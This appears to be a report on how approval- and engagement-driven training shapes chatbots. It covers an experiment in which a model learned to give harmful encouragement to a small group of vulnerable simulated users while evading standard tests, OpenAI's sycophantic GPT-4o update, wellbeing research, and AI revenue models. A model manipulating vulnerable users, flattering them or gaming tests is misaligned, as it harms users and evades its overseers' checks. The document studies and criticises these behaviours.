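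In the most worrying result, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Even such a small group can matter because targeting it raises average approval. If, for example, encouragement raises these users' approval from 0.3 to 0.9 but would lower everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.2, then encouraging only the 2% raises the average from 0.79 to 0.802.

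| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.214 |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting the 2% improves the average only slightly, but it doesn't worsen results among the other 98%, so training favors it. It is also hard to notice, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language rarely contained the cues that triggered the harmful behavior. The trained models often did no worse on those tests than the original.

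Attempts to prevent the problem worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. When another model removed harmful conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

The experiment's weak point is that its user feedback was simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they admit that one setting, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without this hint. The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

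In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience by having two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the version most readers chose. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The table gives results for the method that also trained the models on the readers' comments. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the untrained model.

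| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a 188.6% increase that is the paper's most striking figure. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training. The harms that the researchers measured, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, increased in nine of ten comparisons.

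Qwen's pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra sales, which doesn't fit well with the title's suggestion that the models succeeded by being dishonest. Some of the false claims may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning a small model on its own writing. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports the simulated gain in sales but doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people.

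### How long a trained target lasts

The claim about early profits also requires lock-in, and an old reward model is unlikely to lock a company in by itself. The reward model that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch. On three batches from the following months, it matched 56–58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Meta had to keep collecting new comparisons, and it could ask annotators a different question with each batch.

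The computing needed to change the target is also cheap. Han and colleagues' three versions of Meta AI started from the same point and differed only in the weight on love reactions. One round of training took 256 chips one to two days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a round costs at most about $37,000 (256 × 48 × $3), far less than retooling a video recorder factory.

An old target could more plausibly persist through text written by chatbots. Developers often fine-tune new models on answers from existing ones. If those answers are flattering because an earlier company rewarded approval, the new model may learn to flatter even if its own developer never collected thumbs-up ratings. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it because the companies behind the largest models don't publish their training data. Inherited flattery would be a real case of path dependence, though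 developers who noticed it could filter the data or write new examples.

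## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the evidence on users' wellbeing

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, fed people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two explanations within a week, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

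### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, it tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated that model before launch.

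The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. As an invented example, suppose a candid answer normally scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.06, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

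The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, the small group of people who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

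The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told reporters

Employees told the reporters that OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own accounts mention patterns of use but not whether users came back daily.

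Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. A member of the team said it seemed off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified sycophancy as a problem, and the company released HH anyway because HH's measurements were good.

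The accounts also differ over the version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that employees called GG. OpenAI described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had made ChatGPT better at math, science and coding.

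GG also complicates the explanation because it came out before the April update, so the update's new reward can't account for GG's flattery. OpenAI said in its first account that it already used thumbs-up ratings to teach its models, which could partly explain the flattery. Yang and colleagues found in smaller models that other stages of training can also increase sycophancy.

### How daily use became a metric

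Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it mattered if anyone used the company's products. Until then, OpenAI had judged them mainly by whether the research impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

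OpenAI's history counts against the idea that a company's founding purpose determines what it optimizes for. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, yet within months of having a popular product it was counting users. It had also hired rapidly, often from technology companies whose business depends on keeping people on a screen. New staff may have brought the metric with them from social media, though the interviews don't establish this. But any company with a consumer product would probably have started counting its users eventually.

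OpenAI also had early warning that users' dependence on chatbots could become a problem. In 2020 it supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow such uses, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

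### What the A/B test could and couldn't detect

As far as anyone knows, the test of HH measured approval and use correctly, and people in the test did like it. The complaints that led to its withdrawal came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose tastes may have differed from those of the average person in the test. These users could also compare examples with each other, whereas someone in the test saw only their own conversations and might reasonably have believed HH when it called their idea brilliant.

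Serious harm is much harder to detect in such a test. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

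Suppose OpenAI had tested an update on 100,000 people and compared them with 100,000 others, of whom 70 (0.07%) showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the update raised that rate by a fifth, 84 people in the first group would show such signs. Chance alone typically makes two counts of this size differ by about √(70 + 84) ≈ 12, so the team couldn't tell whether the update had caused the 14 extra cases. But among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people with such signs.

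In April 2025, even a larger test would not have shown OpenAI these cases, because it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. But flattery is easier to measure than rare crises. OpenAI could have given both versions the same few hundred bad business plans and compared the answers. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on one but hadn't made it part of the launch process.

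OpenAI then promised to block launches over behavior and personality problems, even when A/B test results looked good. This would probably have stopped HH, but it doesn't necessarily change what OpenAI is trying to increase. If a team rejects every version that flatters users in more than 10% of test cases and then picks the most popular of the rest, it may well pick one that flatters them in 9.8%. The rule limits the harm that the test can measure, but OpenAI can still use daily use to choose between the versions that pass.

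### The stated target

In August 2025, OpenAI published its clearest statement of what it wants from ChatGPT, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

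OpenAI also says in the statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It adds that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. Whether people return is probably a better guide than how long they spend, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggested with their model, and it doesn't reward long-winded answers.

But return has a weakness that matters more for a confidant than for a search engine. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is kind and may be true, but repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship. A person who spends five minutes every day asking for this reassurance counts as an active user seven days a week, while someone who has one difficult 20-minute conversation and then talks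 to their partner counts once. The statement's measure of return would rank the first outcome higher.

OpenAI did say it wanted to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer. But in its August statement it didn't describe such a measure or say how much weight it would get relative to daily return. The statement is evidence of a company-level goal, whereas the choice of HH had depended on the lower-level measures that teams use to compare versions.

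### GPT-5 and the complaints about it

GPT-5, released the same month, is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to give something up. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A team at MIT also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, but a less clear one when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

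Another update, which OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts, came on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The addendum also introduces a test for emotional reliance, which OpenAI says it built around cases that earlier models handled badly. The error rates therefore don't represent ordinary conversations, and nobody can use them to work out how many users were better off.

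Some users found the new model colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. Their complaints make it hard to argue that the company simply imposed a flattering chatbot on people who would rather have an honest one. The users who had complained in April that ChatGPT was too warm may have been different people, since those who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to write to OpenAI until it stopped. Neither group was necessarily representative of the hundreds of millions of users who didn't complain.

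Missing a chatbot also doesn't show whether it was good or bad for someone. A lonely person may have lost something valuable, but they may also have been relying on the chatbot in place of people who would have argued with them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, attachment to a friendly chatbot grew while enjoyment of it faded, which suggests that a sense of loss is a poor measure of benefit.

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as candid, quirky or friendly. Altman also said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI dropped that plan the following March.

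Personality settings let users choose whether they want a warmer chatbot, but they also bring back some of the risk for those who are most attached. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% describes people who already show signs of a crisis. Mental health professionals told the reporters that constant validation is riskiest for people prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5–15% of the population. Most of them will never have a crisis, so a company that watches only for crises will miss slower effects on them.

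### The push for daily users

Also in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four people with access to the company's Slack told the reporters. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

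A company can meet a goal like this in different ways. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each came on 3.5 days a week, for an average of 400 million users a day. OpenAI could raise that average by 5% by attracting 40 million more people with the same habits, or by persuading existing users to come on 3.675 days a week, about one extra day every six weeks. Faster answers, a better memory or a chatbot that people feel guilty about neglecting could each bring them back that often, and OpenAI couldn't tell which had done so from the count of daily users.

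The choice of HH and the October memo are the most informative evidence on OpenAI's target in 2025, because both concern decisions rather than public statements. In both, daily use was the measure that mattered. The withdrawal of HH and the release of GPT-5 show that OpenAI would sometimes accept a less popular model, at least under public pressure. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's aim to the reporters as "healthy engagement," which fits this record fairly well. OpenAI seems to have tried to increase engagement, with health as a condition on how it did so.

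None of this is good evidence of lock-in. By October the metric was less than three years old, and in his message Turley cited current competition as a reason for pursuing it. A new company in the same market would want daily users too.

### Studies of chatbot use and wellbeing

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT because of a new voice feature. Testers in early 2024 thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI and researchers from MIT then ran two studies, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025). One used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. The other was a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days under different settings.

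The voice feature made no difference to wellbeing, which surprised the researchers. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, and their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

The trial is stronger evidence about voice than about heavy use, because the researchers assigned the settings at random but participants largely decided how much to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. MIT Media Lab concludes that the behavior of both the model and the user can influence the outcome, which is consistent with either explanation.

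Even the result on voice doesn't rule out small effects. If the researchers had divided 981 people into two equal groups, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations:

2.8 × √(2/490) = 0.18.

Adjusting for how people felt at the start could bring this down to perhaps 0.13. Leaving Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect of that size. The real trial also compared more than two settings, so each comparison had fewer people.

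Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, with about twice as many participants, found no discernible difference either. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that a chatbot's manner has a large average effect over four weeks. They can't rule out slower effects, or serious effects in a small minority of users.

An AI's advice may matter more than its manner, because people act on the advice. *Position* cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily take an AI's advice about their lives but are no better off afterwards. That is disappointing, but it isn't evidence of harm. Good career advice may take years to pay off, and wellbeing depends on many things that no adviser controls. Sycophancy is still a concern, because people may follow flattering advice just as readily.

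Two studies by Myra Cheng and colleagues examine flattery. The first, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), found that language models protect users' self-image and endorse questionable accounts of events far more often than people do. The second, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in 2026. *Position* cites it as evidence that flattery makes users less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot.

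If that result holds outside experiments, it is the most worrying one for a company that optimizes for users coming back. A model that makes people more dependent will look better on daily use, while some of the harm will fall on friends and partners, and no company collects their opinion of the answers. But people may not act on the intentions they report to researchers. For example, someone may feel entirely in the right after talking to a chatbot and still apologize the next day.

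The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The families of people in such crises describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others. A month-long trial that compares averages is badly suited to detecting this pattern. But case reports can't show how often such crises happen, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so some people will be in crisis while using it, whatever it tells them.

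### Teenagers and the models of 2026

OpenAI has since made tests of this kind a regular part of its releases. Its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers answers to users under 18, a mental health benchmark, and longer conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. This is a large change from April 2025, when the company had no launch test for flattery.

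Outside testers were much less impressed with the product for teenagers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising less friend-like behavior, a study mode parents can control, and alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to pause marketing the product.

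Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and a few got worse with the new mode. The institute's testers set up more than a dozen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

Testers wrote the prompts, so the results don't measure how often real teenagers run into these failures. But a promised alert that never arrives is a failure, however well ordinary conversations go on average. It is also hard to blame on the pursuit of engagement, because alerting a parent would reduce use of ChatGPT very little. More likely, the feature was hard to build well or OpenAI launched it too early.

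### A mode trained for wellbeing

A more ambitious response is to change the model's training objective. In *Position*, Ashton Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in. The ordinary mode would remain for coding, summaries and other tasks where people can tell at once whether an answer is good.

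In the new mode, users would also pick a role for the model: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that works through a problem with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why by referring to the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Over a long conversation, it would check for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, and could slow down or suggest a different role.

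The paper describes three ways to train such a model. The cheapest is to score single answers for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The next is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how people felt about the result later, for example whether they regretted a decision.

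This third method is for cases where the user gives one report for hundreds of answers. After each answer, the system predicts the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and rewards the answer for any improvement in the predicted outcome. In this invented example, the user reports the true outcome some weeks later.

| Stage | Predicted or actual outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer | 0.5 | – |
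| After an answer that questions the user's plan | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| After an answer that helps to revise it | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| User's later report | 0.8 | +0.1 |

The rewards add up to 0.3, the final outcome minus the starting prediction. The unwelcome first answer earns a slightly negative reward, but the total is positive. The starting prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes, so the conversation with the best outcome still earns the highest total. Errors in the predictions shift reward between answers but leave the total unchanged.

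Whoever uses the method has to choose what counts as a good outcome. If a company replaced the user's report with whether the user came back the next day, the same calculation would train the chatbot to bring users back.

The outcome is also difficult to measure. The paper suggests surveying volunteers days or weeks later with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. People who are doing well may be more likely to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are better off, and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The company receives 180 good reports and 40 bad ones, so 82% of the replies are good when the true share is 60%. Worse, a model that drives away its unhappiest users would appear to be improving.

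Random assignment and persistent follow-up can reduce this bias, and a large provider could afford both. To detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, it would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Time is the greater obstacle. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Luna's system card on October 29, 2026, 22 days after the previous one. If the model changes that often, a new version would replace the one being tested before a 28-day trial ended. A company could still run such trials on its general training methods, which change more slowly than its models.

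Long-term reports also require sensitive data. A provider would need to know, for example, whether someone left their partner or went back to drinking, and to link the answer to a conversation. The paper proposes keeping this data collection voluntary and minimal, and points out that the current practice of training on engagement also affects people's lives but gets no such scrutiny. That is a fair reply, although the company holding the data would also be the one profiting from use.

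Paternalism is the harder objection, because someone has to decide what a good life includes. A coach that challenges users based on the company's idea of wellbeing could be worse than a flatterer, because it would have more authority. A user's interests can also conflict with someone else's, as when advice that helps one person leave a marriage without regret is bad for their spouse. To address these problems, the paper relies on choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the model, but it acknowledges that defaults and labels would still influence people.

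Being able to switch the mode off at any time protects users from an overbearing coach, but it also lets them return to the agreeable version when they most need to be challenged. A compromise would let users decide in advance how hard it should be to switch. Most participants in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song kept such limits on their phone use, so there is some demand for them. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth might not want such limits, and an optional mode would not help them.

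## AI revenue in 2026: subscriptions, business customers and advertising

Who pays for a chatbot partly determines a company's reasons for training it to serve people's wellbeing or just to bring them back every day. OpenAI's first customers were software developers, who began buying access to its models in 2020. The research firm Sacra puts the company's annualized revenue at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022, before ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT got its first paid plan in February 2023 and helped raise annualized revenue to $2 billion that year, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025.

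Developers were therefore OpenAI's first paying customers, though consumers were probably its first large source of revenue. OpenAI began counting ChatGPT's daily users within months of launch. If its earliest revenue had fixed what the company optimized for, it would have kept judging its models mainly by what developers could build with them.

### Who pays now

Most recent revenue figures for AI companies are annualized run rates, which can differ greatly from a year's actual revenue. OpenAI ended 2025 at an annualized $20 billion but took in $13.07 billion over the year, according to the leaked accounts described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its run rate for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When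 It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. More than half of its revenue comes from business customers, and annualized revenue from them doubled in the third quarter. Consumer subscriptions probably make up most of the rest.

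Anthropic, which went public in November, depends even more on businesses. Sacra's *Anthropic* draws on the company's share prospectus, which splits revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. Subscriptions include team and company plans, so the consumer share must be less than 21%.

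About 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of the other 40 million customers. Coding is a large part of the business, though recent figures for it are scarce. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

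| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (November) | About $80 billion (October, Sacra's estimate) |
| Business customers | More than half of revenue | At least 74%, if all customers paying $100,000 or more are businesses |
| Subscriptions | Probably most of the rest | 21%, including business plans |
| Advertising | $2–3 billion annualized, or 4–6% | None |
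| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |

These figures don't show which uses are profitable. A use can cover its own costs while the company loses money, because much of the loss may come from training new models. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish full accounts. Anthropic's accounts are public, but they don't separate the cost of serving customers from other computing expenses.

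Anthropic is at least close to making an overall profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, or a profit of $1.6 billion excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The company's net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The first profitable use of generative AI is therefore still unknown, although the order in which its uses began to bring in large revenue is fairly clear.

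### Erotica and companion chatbots

Erotica was not an early source of revenue for ChatGPT. OpenAI was already earning billions of dollars from other uses when it announced its plan to allow erotic conversations in October 2025, and it dropped the plan in March 2026 without launching the feature.

OpenAI may have earned a little from adult use much earlier, through Replika, a companion app that used its model in 2020. This link would have been more direct than the one between video recorder makers and adult films, because a developer who pays by usage pays more when its customers send more messages. But there is no good evidence that Replika's fees were large or influenced what OpenAI measured.

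Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, added flirtatious companions to its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. Even if adult conversations make up a large share of Grok's use, they would be its first profitable use only if they brought in more than they cost to serve. Free users can add to that cost by sending many messages.

Heavy use of an AI product doesn't necessarily make it profitable. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. One bankruptcy doesn't prove that companion chatbots can't make money, and legal trouble may have mattered more than the cost of long conversations. But so far, the popular story about pornography fits generative AI poorly. Business software is the larger and better-documented source of early revenue.

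### What each way of charging rewards

Each extra chatbot answer has a noticeable computing cost, unlike another hour of scrolling. Suppose an answer costs one cent to produce, a light user asks for 300 answers a month, and a heavy user asks for 2,400. The table shows the company's monthly profit from each user at invented prices.

| How the company charges | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
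| Subscription of $20 | $17.00 | −$4.00 |
| Usage fee of 2 cents an answer | $3.00 | $24.00 |
| Ads paid by the showing, worth 1.5 cents an answer | $1.50 | $12.00 |
| Ads paid by the purchase, with two purchases worth $5 each | $7.00 | −$14.00 |

With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer is someone who rarely uses the service but never cancels. Such customers are rare, because people who hardly use a service tend to notice that they don't need it. An AI company therefore has a reason to make each visit useful, so that customers stay, and short, so that they cost less to serve. These incentives are better for users than Netflix's, because an extra hour of viewing cost Netflix little.

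Most subscriptions also limit use. Anthropic sells a $20 monthly plan and, for people who need more, plans at $100 and $200 a month. A heavy user who moves from the $20 plan to the $200 plan pays ten times as much. This makes the pricing partly based on usage, which weakens the incentive to keep visits short.

With usage fees, an AI company earns more when customers use its models more. Developers pay for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Anthropic charges $20 for every million that its Opus 5.5 model writes. A customer pays $4 for the output of a programming task if the model writes 200,000 tokens, and $6 if it writes 300,000 to do the same work.

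The customer can see that bill, though, and can easily leave. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no multiyear commitment, and companies often move work between Anthropic and OpenAI when a new model comes out. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, because existing customers did not increase their spending. A business buyer seems much quicker to punish a bad product than someone attached to a chatbot.

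Coding customers also reward work that a computer can check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so an AI developer can train a model on the results without asking whether anyone liked the answer. This makes flattery less likely to be rewarded. But tests are proxies too, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues also found that training on checkable tasks does not necessarily make a model more candid in conversation.

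When advertisers pay each time an ad is shown, long conversations are valuable because they have room for more ads. When advertisers pay only for purchases, the best conversation may be a short one that ends in a sale, and the value of longer conversations depends on how many extra purchases they produce. The table assumes that both users buy the same amount. If the heavy user made eight times as many purchases as the light user, the company would make $56 on that user instead of losing $14, and more use would again be better for the company.

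### One model for different customers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same underlying models to programmers, office workers and people who want to talk about their lives. A company can, to some extent, tune a model separately for each group. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Han and colleagues' experiments with Meta AI showed that training a variant can be cheap. Most of the work is probably in testing each variant and keeping it up to date.

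However, tuning can't always separate the targets. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI kept the March update, which was also sycophantic, because it improved the model's math, science and coding.

If a company has to offer everyone the same model, its mix of revenue can determine which one it chooses. Suppose a warmer version of a chatbot would raise revenue from consumers by 2% but lower revenue from businesses by 1%, perhaps because it writes longer answers. A company that gets 55% of its revenue from businesses would gain 0.35% overall and release it. One that gets 75% from businesses would lose 0.25% and reject it, so consumers would get a less flattering chatbot because of the company's business customers.

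This makes the growth of business revenue a useful test for lock-in. Businesses want finished work, which a count of daily users doesn't measure well. If OpenAI kept releasing the versions that brought people back most often, even when doing so drove away more valuable business customers, it would still be optimizing for frequent use after revenue had stopped supporting that target. It is too early to tell, because OpenAI's business revenue has grown only recently.

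### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American users of the free version and of Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI placed the ads below the answers and marked them as sponsored. More than 600 advertisers took part in the pilot, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. In May, OpenAI introduced a tool that lets businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff.

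OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion by August 31, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that in the autumn ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and showed ads in 83 countries. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that the annualized figure had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30.

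The $3 billion run rate may not last. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that brands spend more on ads around Cyber Monday. An annualized $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million, so a few unusually good days would be enough to raise the run rate from $2 billion to $3 billion.

Advertising is also still a small part of OpenAI's business. If ad revenue rose steadily between the reported dates and stayed at the Cyber Monday pace through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026, roughly 2.5% of the $35 billion OpenAI expects for the year. In April, the company expected $2.5 billion from ads, according to The Daily Upside.

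Even at the Cyber Monday pace, ads bring in at most $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them more ads.

### Why separate ads can still reward more use

ChatGPT's answers and its ads come from separate systems. OpenAI uses a custom language model to infer what the user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) adds that the system may also use people's wider activity in ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. The company promises that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers don't receive private conversations.

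This separation addresses a real danger. Someone who asks which running shoes to buy should get the same recommendation whether or not a shoe company has paid for the space underneath. But it doesn't settle whether OpenAI tries to increase use, because advertising revenue is

number of answers × ads per answer × revenue per ad.

Advertising can make longer conversations more valuable to OpenAI even if advertisers have no influence over the answers. Suppose ChatGPT ends its advice on shoes by offering to compare three pairs. The offer may be helpful, but it also creates another opportunity to show an ad when the user is closer to buying. If OpenAI tested versions with and without such offers and kept the one that people used more, ad revenue could rise even if the team that trained the model didn't know who the advertisers were.

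If a new version increased the number of answers by 5% and nothing else changed, annualized ad revenue of $3 billion would rise by $150 million. That is only 0.3% of OpenAI's total run rate, before subtracting the computing cost of the extra answers. OpenAI also set its goal of 5% more daily users in October 2025, four months before it sold its first ad. Advertising therefore can't by itself explain the target, though the company may already have expected to sell ads. Ad revenue does give OpenAI another reason to keep the target.

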